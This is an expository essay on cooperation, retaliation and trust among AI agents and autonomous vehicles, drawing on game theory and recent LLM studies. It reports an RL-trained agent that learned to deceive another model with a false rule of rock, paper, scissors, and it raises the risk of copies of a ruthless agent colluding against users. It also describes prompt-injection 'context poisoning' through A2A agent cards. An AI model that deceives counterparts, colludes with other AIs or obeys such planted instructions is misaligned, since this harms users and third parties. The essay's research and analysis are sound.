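Developers can train language models to reciprocate, but ordinary training tends to make them greedy instead. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first trained several open models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Each agent's reward was its own score in a repeated game. All the models became greedy, even those that began by cooperating.

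The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the agent could expect on average. Ordinary training strengthens each move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight × counterpart's advantage × sum of the agent's own recent advantages.

If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive, and training strengthens moves that also help the counterpart. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative, and training strengthens moves that hurt the counterpart. So the agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, even though nobody programmed in a rule such as tit-for-tat.

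Piche and colleagues tested the agents in two games about dividing items. In the first, players claimed shares of hats, books and balls, each worth more to one player than to the other. In the second, they told each other how much they valued some coins and then claimed shares of them. Together, players scored the most if each item went to whoever valued it more, but each could gain by claiming everything. The table shows average scores per round, in the same order as the agents in each pair.

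| Pair | Dividing items | Dividing coins after messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

A greedy agent scored 141.7 against an unconditionally cooperative agent but only 86.5 against an Advantage Alignment agent. Two Advantage Alignment agents scored 109.8 against each other, so greed was no longer the better strategy. In one recorded game, an Advantage Alignment agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own, then went back to cooperating two rounds later when its counterpart did.

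The second row of the table is less reassuring, because the Advantage Alignment agents scored well above the cooperative agents they faced and so partly free-rode on them. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, a developer who wants an agent to resist exploitation should also test whether it exploits agents that never retaliate.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against opponents that no longer learned. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model run with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat. In the coin game, a hand of rock, paper or scissors decided who valued the coins more, and the agent sometimes told GPT-OSS that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS believed it and claimed fewer coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher. This is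 more direct evidence for conditional caution than the scores, since it shows a self-interested learner changing its behavior in response to its opponent's.

The method isn't yet dependable. The successful agents all used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, all three runs broke down. Simply instructing a model to reciprocate produced something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the two games of division.

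An agent can reciprocate based on its own experience only if it meets the same counterpart again. Otherwise, it has to rely on what others report. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents take turns giving and receiving help, always with a new partner. A donor who helps loses *c*, and the recipient gains *b*, which is larger. After each round, the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

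An agent that refuses to help saves *c* now. If others learn of the refusal and refuse to help it in return, it loses *b* in the next round, when it would have received help. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *γb* is at least *c*, where *γ* is how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one. Without gossip, nobody learns of the refusal, so helping is never worthwhile.

The eight models, which newer ones have since overtaken, mostly behaved accordingly when the game had no fixed end.

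| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

In games with a known final round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, since a good reputation has no value after the game ends. Some chat models kept helping.

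Gossip also protected the group against exploitation. When a newcomer never helped anybody, the other agents helped it less and less as bad reports about it spread. Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted false ones.

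Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and didn't explain what the numbers meant. A bare signal also doesn't show whether an agent refuses everybody or only known defectors. An agent that practises conditional caution could therefore get the same bad reputation as the agents it is guarding against. Zhu and colleagues warn that such a system could unfairly shut people out, and recommend ways to check whether reports are true.

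### What retaliation costs at a merge

In all these games, an agent loses nothing by withholding cooperation from a defector. A member who pays nothing into the pot keeps the money, and a donor who refuses to help saves *c*.

At the merge, by contrast, a cautious vehicle that yields to a pusher gets 0, and one that pushes back crashes and gets −4. It can recover that loss only if the crash changes how the pusher behaves later. If both vehicles yielded from then on, the cautious one would get 1 per merge instead of 0 and would recover its loss after four merges. With the more realistic crash loss of 20,000, each vehicle would lose about 10,000, and the cautious one would need about 10,000 further merges with the same pusher to recover. Two vehicles on a public road may never meet again. Most of the benefit would go to other vehicles that the pusher met, while the retaliating vehicle and its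 passengers would bear the harm from the crash.

Retaliation also goes wrong when agents misread each other. Suppose two vehicles meet at the same merge every day, and each copies what the other did the day before. Both start by yielding, but each has a 1% chance per merge of doing the opposite of what it should, perhaps because a sensor mistook a late brake for a push. After about 50 merges on average, one of them pushes by mistake. The other pushes the next day, and they keep taking turns pushing until a second mistake, which is equally likely to make both yield again or to make both push every day.

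In the long run, a quarter of the pair's merges fall in each cell of the merge table, however rare the mistakes are. Each vehicle averages −0.25, and one merge in four ends in a crash. Each would average 1 if both always yielded, and 0.8 in the random equilibrium.

Forgiveness largely prevents the feuds. If each vehicle pushes back only half the time, a mistake leads to just one more push on average. A vehicle that always pushes still averages −1 against such a counterpart, so it doesn't benefit from pushing. But half of its merges end in a crash, so forgiveness doesn't make this kind of deterrence acceptable on a road. Such deterrence makes more sense for negotiating agents, which can penalize a low offer with an equally tough counteroffer.

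Cautious agents can also start feuds by expecting too much of each other. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. Some players learned from experience which moves scored highest. The others followed a fixed rule, cooperating only if a minimum number of their neighbours had just cooperated. When all the players were learners, they cooperated about 47% of the time.

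| Cooperating neighbours required | Effect of adding more rule-followers |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Cooperation rises steadily |
| 3 | Cooperation rises until they make up about 30% of players, then falls |
| 4 | Cooperation falls |

Rule-followers that cooperated only if three or four neighbours did were often next to each other, so they defected on each other. If everyone followed such a rule and half of the players cooperated at the start, cooperation died out.

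Rules that were too lenient let the learners exploit the rule-followers. When rule-followers required no cooperative neighbours or only one, overall cooperation rose, but the learners cooperated less than before. When rule-followers required two, half of their neighbours, and made up a small part of the population, the learners cooperated more, apparently to get the rule-followers to cooperate. This threshold was therefore strict enough to influence the learners without causing a collapse.

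These results come from one grid and a weak temptation to defect. When three neighbors were required and the temptation was somewhat stronger, everybody defected whatever the mixture. Still, the results fit Willis and colleagues' finding that occasional errors help aggressive strategies. A cautious agent should begin by cooperating, tolerate some bad behavior, and resume cooperation soon after its counterpart does.

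Payoff tables for two agents also leave out the effects on everyone else. If a crash at a merge holds up 200 cars for ten minutes, other people lose about 33 hours. The passengers in the aggressive vehicle probably didn't choose how it merges. Refusing to trade with an aggressive purchasing agent can leave a hospital or school without supplies, even though its staff never saw the negotiation.

### A fixed floor and selective concessions

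A cautious agent can avoid most of these problems by keeping the same minimum safety standard for everyone and refusing concessions only to counterparts that abuse them. An AV would still brake for any vehicle that cuts in, but it would no longer open a gap for one that has repeatedly forced its way in.

Misjudgements do much less harm under this policy. If the AV wrongly refuses a courteous driver a gap, that driver gets 0 instead of 1, whereas a crash would give them −4.

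Refusing to yield when it is safe can be enough to remove the advantage of aggression. Suppose the AV can safely keep its place in a share *f* of merges, for example by closing the gap early, and has to brake in the rest. A vehicle that always pushes gets 0 when the AV keeps its place and 2 when it brakes, so it averages 2(1 − *f*). A courteous driver averages 1, so pushing does worse than courtesy once *f* exceeds one half. If *f* is 0.3, pushing averages 1.4, and a fine or other penalty worth more than 0.4 per merge would make it worse than courtesy.

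But an aggressor that waits until the AV has to brake reduces *f* to zero, and selective concessions then achieve nothing on their own. This is a serious weakness of the policy on roads, but it justifies outside penalties rather than making AVs less willing to brake. The earlier proposal that a vehicle should occasionally refuse to yield at random would deter these aggressors too, but only by putting people at risk.

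It can also be hard to say which behaviors belong to the floor. Waiting until a pedestrian has fully cleared the crossing might be a precaution or a courtesy, and a company under pressure to deliver faster journeys has an incentive to call inconvenient precautions courtesies. An agent that changes the floor during an encounter could justify almost anything, so developers should define the floor in advance, and someone other than the developer should be able to check it.

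The hardest cases are Prisoner's Dilemmas with high stakes. Suppose two companies are racing to release an AI system, and one of them skips a month of safety tests. If the other keeps testing, it may lose the market to a less careful rival, which could leave everyone less safe than if both had hurried. The company that kept testing could argue that its tests were always a concession, made on the understanding that its rival would test too.

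That argument has some force when the tests protect only the company's own customers from minor faults. It is much weaker when a failure would hurt outsiders, since a second untested system adds to the danger they face from the first. A cautious company can still withhold other things from its rival, such as shared research or computing power. A legal minimum for testing at both companies would be better than either response, because it would remove the advantage of skipping the tests.

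Selective concessions can also treat people unfairly. A learner driver who brakes late or a visitor used to different traffic rules may look aggressive without meaning to be. Hammond and colleagues' two driving models blocked an emergency vehicle because each followed a different country's rules. An agent that withholds favours after a single incident would punish many such people. It would do better to wait for a pattern of aggression and to keep offering courtesies that take little effort, which can also set an example.

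It is better for an agent to decide when to yield based on its counterpart's behavior than on its brand. Hintze and Adami imagine a car maker called Edison whose cars give way more readily to other Edisons as a form of advertising. This policy gives other drivers no reason to be courteous, because how they drive doesn't affect how an Edison treats them. Identity is useful mainly as evidence of behavior the agent hasn't been able to observe.

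### Whose concession is it to make?

When an agent bargains for someone, that person bears the loss from any concession it makes, so a developer can't simply tell it to be generous. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. The company is also reportedly considering how suspicious its agents should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come from unnamed people rather than published rules.

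Lawyers are a sensible model because they separate the two kinds of restraint. A lawyer may refuse any concession the client doesn't want to make, but may not forge a document because the other side did. Similarly, a negotiating agent could keep its standards of honesty and data protection whatever its counterpart does, and adjust only its offers.

Anthropic's book-trading experiment, Project Swap, gives some idea of how much a client loses when their agent is generous. Colliander reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to look after their owner's interests while also helping everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the gain from replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with a stronger one.

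According to 凤凰网, some of the considerate agents accepted a book their owner had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. With a gap of 0.02, an owner would gain little from an agent that worked hard to figure out who deserved such kindness. But only a free book among colleagues was at stake. An employee would have good reason to complain if their agent gave up part of their salary so that the employer's agent could report a success.

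According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document, rather like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document could state how much the agent may give away, and whether it may give more to a counterpart that has also made concessions. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. A user who has to approve every concession keeps control but loses much of the convenience, so it would make sense for the agent to ask only about large ones.

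Rules like those for human agents may further limit an AI agent's generosity. Anthropic's researchers note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An AI broker with the same duty to seek the best price couldn't accept a worse one merely to be kind to a cooperative counterpart, but it could do so to close a deal that its client would otherwise lose or to keep a supplier that the client will need again.

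## Can an agent know that its counterpart is a cautious AI?

An agent can often check who published its counterpart, and sometimes what the counterpart's owner has allowed it to do. It can rarely check how cautious the counterpart is, because none of the main protocols for AI agents or vehicles certifies that. This partly protects cautious agents, because aggressive agents could target any agent that proved it would always give way.

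### What a caution label is worth

At the merge, a selfish vehicle gains by pushing only if it expects the other vehicle to yield more than 80% of the time. Suppose it meets an unmarked vehicle and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will yield. Pushing then has an average payoff of 0.2 and yielding 0.7, so the selfish vehicle yields. If the other vehicle is truthfully labeled as one that always yields, the selfish vehicle pushes and is certain to get 2. The label therefore reduces the cautious vehicle's payoff from 1, which it would have got from mutual yielding, to 0.

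The same label also helps when two cautious vehicles meet. The merge table assumes that two yielding vehicles sort out the order without loss, but in practice both may wait. If waiting lowers each vehicle's payoff by 0.5, each gets 0.5. Two vehicles that recognise each other as cautious could instead follow a right-of-way rule, such as priority for the main lane, and average 1 each over many merges.

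Whether a cautious vehicle should show its label depends on which vehicles it meets. Showing the label gains it 0.5 with each cautious counterpart and loses it 1 with each selfish one that would otherwise have yielded. If all the selfish vehicles would otherwise have yielded, showing the label is worthwhile only when more than two thirds of the traffic is cautious.

A label is safer in a Stag Hunt. Suppose two companies' agents get 3 each if both check messages for forgery, an agent that checks alone gets 0, and one that skips the checks gets 2 whatever the other does. Checking is then worthwhile only if the other agent checks more than two thirds of the time. With truthful labels, each agent knows that the other will check, and neither can exploit this because skipping the checks would earn it 2 instead of 3.

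The wording of the label also matters. An agent labeled "I always yield" invites pushing. An aggressor can expect to gain much less from an agent labeled "I always brake in time, but I keep my place when it is safe unless you take turns", at least if the aggressor can't wait until the other vehicle has to brake. A cautious agent would therefore rather prove that the second label is true of it.

### Who would fake it?

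In Chicken, an agent can gain by pretending to be aggressive. A vehicle that convinced everyone it never yields would go first at every merge. Pretending to be cautious helps only when cautious agents yield only to agents they believe are also cautious. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it helps as soon as anyone cooperates with an agent because it is labeled cautious.

Biologists know this problem from the "green beard", Richard Dawkins's name for a thought experiment by W. D. Hamilton. In it, a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Carriers do well until a mutant appears that has the beard but doesn't help. The mutant receives as much help as the others and gives none, so its descendants replace the helpers.

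The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1990 that a signal can start cooperation in a population of defectors. A few mutants use a new signal, the "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against everyone else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation brings each player 1, mutual defection 0 and exploiting a cooperator 1.1, the mutants do as well as the defectors when they meet one and better when they meet each other, so they spread. But an agent that gives the handshake and then defects gets 1.1 from each mutant it meets, so it spreads in turn. In a Stag Hunt, this impostor would do worse than an honest partner, so the handshake can last.

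A label therefore stays informative only if faking it costs more than it brings in. A label that is just a line of text can be copied for free. If a false label is worth 1 per merge and a vehicle merges ten times a day, the label is worth 3,650 a year, so a one-off certification fee of 100 won't deter anyone. A fee also does little to separate fakers from honest makers, because both have to pay it. A penalty for labelled vehicles that push falls mainly on the fakers, but if inspectors catch only one push in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter them.

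Current language models need little evidence that a counterpart is similar to them before they cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave models a similarity score for their counterpart before a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in some runs told them that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated on the basis of these scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. An impostor could probably influence such models with an official-looking number.

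Cryptographers have built protocols called secret handshakes, which let two parties discover that they belong to the same group only if both do, and reveal nothing to an outsider. This would let cautious vehicles recognise each other without revealing their caution to everyone else. It wouldn't protect them from an aggressor that had obtained a member's key.

### Reading the other agent's program

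Software agents could in principle inspect each other's code instead of relying on labels. Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 as program equilibrium, in which each owner submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move.

In Willis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5. Suppose both owners submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both owners get 3. An owner who submits a different program meets defection and gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing programs, even though the game lasts a single round with no chance to retaliate later.

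One extra space in the text would break this agreement. A program could instead simulate its counterpart and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed avoiding this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and simulate otherwise. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations runs through 20 programs on average before one cooperates without simulating, and then all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets only 1.2 on average against a program of this kind.

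Chicken is harder because reading code doesn't remove the need for a threat. Suppose a vehicle's program takes turns with identical programs and pushes against all others. Nobody gains by submitting a different program, but if someone submits "always push" anyway, the two vehicles crash. If the program instead yields to unfamiliar programs, "always push" gets a payoff of 2 every time. The threat to push back deters this, but at a merge it violates the safety floor.

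The result can also be lopsided. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that program equilibrium has a "folk theorem" much like the one for repeated games. Roughly, any outcome can be stable if it gives each side more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. At the merge, that amount is 0, so an arrangement in which one vehicle goes first nine times in ten can be stable, since it gives the two vehicles 1.8 and 0.2.

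The practical obstacles are severe for agents built on language models. The relevant "code" includes billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell what they do by reading them. The owner's private instructions may matter just as much. The counterpart also needs proof that the code it inspected is the code that is running. Few companies would agree to such an inspection, since publishing their code and instructions would reveal trade secrets and help attackers find weaknesses.

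### Cooperating with whoever is similar

A less intrusive method reveals only how similar two agents are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld and colleagues, describes a framework in which each agent submits a policy and both then see a number that measures how much the two policies differ. A policy might be to cooperate if the difference is below 10%. If one agent's owner switches to a policy that always defects, the measured difference should rise, and the other agent should defect as well.

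A similarity score can support cooperation in a single round, without the threat of later punishment. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* compares this with a repeated game in which players see only whether they have acted alike in every round so far. That signal resembles a similarity score, but players in the repeated game cooperate because a defection would bring defection in every later round.

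*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave its models something weaker, a fixed score that wouldn't change if they defected. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Many models treated a score of *X* as the chance that the counterpart would make the same choice they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, cooperating earns 2*X* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *X* is above 50%. A few models assumed that a dissimilar counterpart would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%.

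Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would give the agent reason to expect the best outcome, and an agent's own cooperation is evidence that a near-copy will cooperate too. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Since cooperating doesn't cause the counterpart to cooperate, it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

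The nine models also responded differently to the similarity score. Without a score, all except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, often because it treated the counterpart's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Phrasing also mattered, since Gemma stopped cooperating at 80% similarity when the prompt described it as a 20% difference.

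The researchers measured the actual similarity of five of the models using questions about morality, personality and decision theory, and the scores ranged from 62% to 99%. One of the five was GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score. A cooperative model that trusted a high score would probably have cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini and got nothing.

The researchers then let the models play each other with these scores. The averages below would be 2 if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone defected.

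| Basis of the similarity score | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the exam questions differed widely, so their similarity scores were low and almost none of them cooperated. But when the models read each other's answers and reasoning, they judged themselves much more alike, and cooperation rose. Average payoffs also don't show exploitation, because when a cooperator meets a defector, the pair still averages 1.5.

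Two agents can also be similar without being cautious. Two copies of a ruthless agent, for example, may cooperate with each other in ways that harm their users or third parties, a risk the researchers raise. Similarity doesn't settle who goes first either. If two exact copies meet at the merge and mutual waiting brings each only 0.5, their best shared strategy is for each to push about 9% of the time. Each would then average 0.55, and they would crash about once in 120 merges, so they would still need a right-of-way rule.

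### When models think they face themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that whether a model cooperates more with itself depends on the instructions and the setting. In their experiment, models played a public goods game in pairs for 20 rounds. In each round, a model could contribute up to 10 points, and it got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers described the opponent as "another AI agent", and in the other half they falsely told each model that it was playing itself. They also told the models to put collective welfare first, told them to maximise their own payoff, or gave neither instruction. In the first study, they reminded the models of the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for their reasoning. In the second, they reworded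 the prompts and dropped the reminders and the request for reasoning.

The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it believed that it was playing itself.

| Model | First study, both told to be collective | First study, both told to be selfish | Second study, both told to be collective | Second study, both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
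| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, collective models became less generous and selfish models more generous when told that their counterpart had their own name. The models may have expected a copy of themselves to reason as cleverly as they did, which would worry a cooperative model but give a selfish one a potential partner. They rarely mentioned this in their reasoning, so this explanation is a guess. In the second study, the effects were much smaller, not always statistically significant, and partly reversed for Llama and Qwen3.

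The reminders may have caused some of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 at one point complained about the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent's name, and the repetition may have made it suspicious of the prompt.

In a third study, the models actually played three copies of themselves. When told this, a collective Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more, the opposite of its response in the two-player games. A selfish Sonnet 4 didn't change significantly, a selfish Qwen3 gave more, and a selfish Llama gave less. Long and Teplica tested only four models, all since replaced, in an artificial game. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that telling agents they share a model will make them cooperate. The first two studies also show how easily an impostor could use another model's name, since the prompt was the models' only evidence of who they were playing.

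### What present protocols prove

Companies are now building the systems through which agents introduce themselves. The most general is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An agent that offers a service under A2A publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, provider, version, skills, address and login requirements.

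For purchases, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes "mandates", signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and how it may pay. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, turns the user's approval into evidence that banks and merchants can check for themselves. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs the agent's identity into its web requests, which AP2 doesn't do.

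Vehicles have separate standards. Basic safety messages broadcast a vehicle's position, speed and heading several times a second. Newer manoeuvre-sharing messages, such as those in the American standard SAE J3186, let a vehicle request room to merge and let other vehicles agree or refuse.

| Scheme | Identity | Authority | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Who signed the card, if anyone did | Not proved by the card | Only the publisher's own description |
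| AP2 mandate | Not the agent's | What the user authorised | A record of purchases, for disputes |
| Verifiable Intent | The user's key | What the user approved | Evidence for checking purchases against the approval |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's | Not proved by the identity signature | Nothing |
| Vehicle manoeuvre messages | Hidden from other road users | Permission to send such messages | An announced plan, without proof that the vehicle will follow it |

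None of them shows that an agent is cautious. An A2A publisher could describe its agent as cautious in the free-text description or list "fair negotiation" as a skill, but *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out that skills have no defined meaning beyond names, tags and examples. A publisher could also define an extension for caution, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) repeats the protocol's advice to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted.

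Signatures on cards are optional. A publisher signs a card by putting it into a standard format and computing a signature with a private key. A client repeats the formatting and checks the signature with the public key, which reveals any later change to the card. The Linux Foundation calls this "cryptographic identity verification", but a card with a valid signature can still contain a false description. Ghumare is more careful, noting that the signature protects the card's integrity and that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

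Reading a card can itself be risky. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and "context poisoning", in which the descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model that reads them. An agent that looked for signs of caution in a card's free text could be exposed to such instructions.

A2A does let an agent show one kind of caution, by pausing a task to ask for authorisation, for example before a destructive action. The client sees the request, but the protocol doesn't prove that the agent will pause every time it should. A2A also leaves out anything like program equilibrium by design, because one of its guiding principles is that agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

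The payment mandates specify who may do what, for whom and under what constraints, which is how Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes the question. This is useful to a cautious buyer. If the user has authorised at most $100, a seller can't get $120 however hard it bargains. But the limit can also work against the buyer, like the label at the merge. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The mandate for the purchase goes to the merchant, and a seller that can read this condition has little reason to offer $80. AP2 supports revealing only the necessary details to each party, so designers should hide the buyer's highest price from the seller.

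Privacy protections make it hard for vehicles on the road to build reputations. Vehicles sign their messages with certificates that show they are authorized to send them, but they change certificates often to prevent tracking. If a driver agrees to let an AV in and then closes the gap, other vehicles will not recognize that driver at the next merge. The authority that issues certificates can exclude vehicles that send false data, but to exclude those that break agreements, it would need a way to tell a broken promise from a change of plan forced by traffic.

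A more trustworthy caution label would have to come from somebody other than the agent's maker. An independent tester could run one version of an agent through staged encounters, issue a signed certificate of the results, and withdraw it when the maker updates the software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, has a working group on authenticating agents, led by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Authentication would let a counterpart check that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, but someone would still have to test the agent.

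### How aircraft do it

For decades, aviation has used a system that adapts to its counterpart. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS II, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. When both aircraft have TCAS II, each chooses a direction and sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number changes its choice.

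If the other aircraft has only a transponder that reports its altitude, TCAS II works out an escape without relying on the other aircraft's help. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, the system can only warn the pilots. It can't detect an aircraft that has no transponder.

The system varies how it avoids a collision according to the other aircraft's equipment, but it tries to avoid one with every aircraft it can, regardless of the other pilot's character. It also includes the tie-break that two cautious vehicles need at a merge. Because the tie-break uses an identification number that has nothing to do with caution, a pilot gains nothing by seeming aggressive.

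This is easier in the air than on the road because both crews badly want to avoid a collision and neither cares much whether it climbs or descends, so there is hardly anything to exploit. Some free-riding remains, because the owner of a light aircraft with only a transponder benefits from the airliners' manoeuvres without buying a TCAS II.

An agent may know that its counterpart has the right equipment and still not know how it will behave. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the collision-avoidance system TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and 71 people died in the collision. The current version, 7.1, checks whether the aircraft are following its instructions and can reverse them if one isn't.

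### Judging caution from conduct

Where no protocol helps, an agent can watch what its counterpart does. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* describes a simulated AV that does this while merging. The AV represents a driver's style as a number from 0, for a driver who cares only about comfort, to 1, for one who cares only about speed. It starts with an estimate of 0.5 and predicts how the driver will react when it accelerates towards the gap. If the driver reacts differently, the AV narrows the range of possible styles, moves its estimate to the middle of the new range, and tries again.

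In one test, the autonomous vehicle (AV) accelerated after about two seconds. The driver behind the gap sped up half a second later to keep it out, so the AV gave up and merged in front of a more conservative driver further back. When all the drivers were aggressive, the AV kept slowing down until it could join the road. It had no collisions in 100 runs of the first scenario, while three other methods had collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6%.

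This poses the same danger to cautious drivers as the caution label. The AV looks for the driver most likely to give way and takes the space in front of them. Somebody has to let it in, and the conservative driver may not mind much, but if every AV did this, the same drivers would do most of the yielding.

The study doesn't report how often the estimates were wrong, and it made the task easier by assuming that a driver's style never changes. A real driver may be patient one day and rushed the next. If 20% of drivers push and a test classifies 90% of each type correctly, it would label 26 out of 100 drivers as pushers, and 8 of those would be courteous. A cautious AV that refused concessions to all 26 would be wrong about almost a third of them. If it waited for a second, independent sign of aggression, that share would fall to about 5%, but a single merge rarely offers two independent signs.

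The same imperfect test is accurate enough for an aggressor. Of the 74 drivers it labels as yielding, only 2 push. Pushing against this group averages 1.84, while yielding averages 0.97. Without the test, neither choice would be better. A cautious agent therefore needs more accurate information to withhold concessions fairly than an aggressive agent needs to exploit a cautious one.

Drivers can also fool such a test. Those who know that AVs probe by accelerating can speed up for half a second to look aggressive, and lose almost nothing by doing so. This only works if they can tell that the other vehicle is an AV, as people in field tests could when it was visibly marked.

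Software agents are easier to probe. A buyer's agent could open hundreds of negotiations with a shop's agent under different names, make a low offer in each, and walk away once it had learned how quickly the shop gives in. The shop can make this harder by requiring a verified identity or a small deposit before it bargains. Existing protocols would be useful here, because the shop's agent can recognise a counterpart it has already met without knowing whether that counterpart is cautious.
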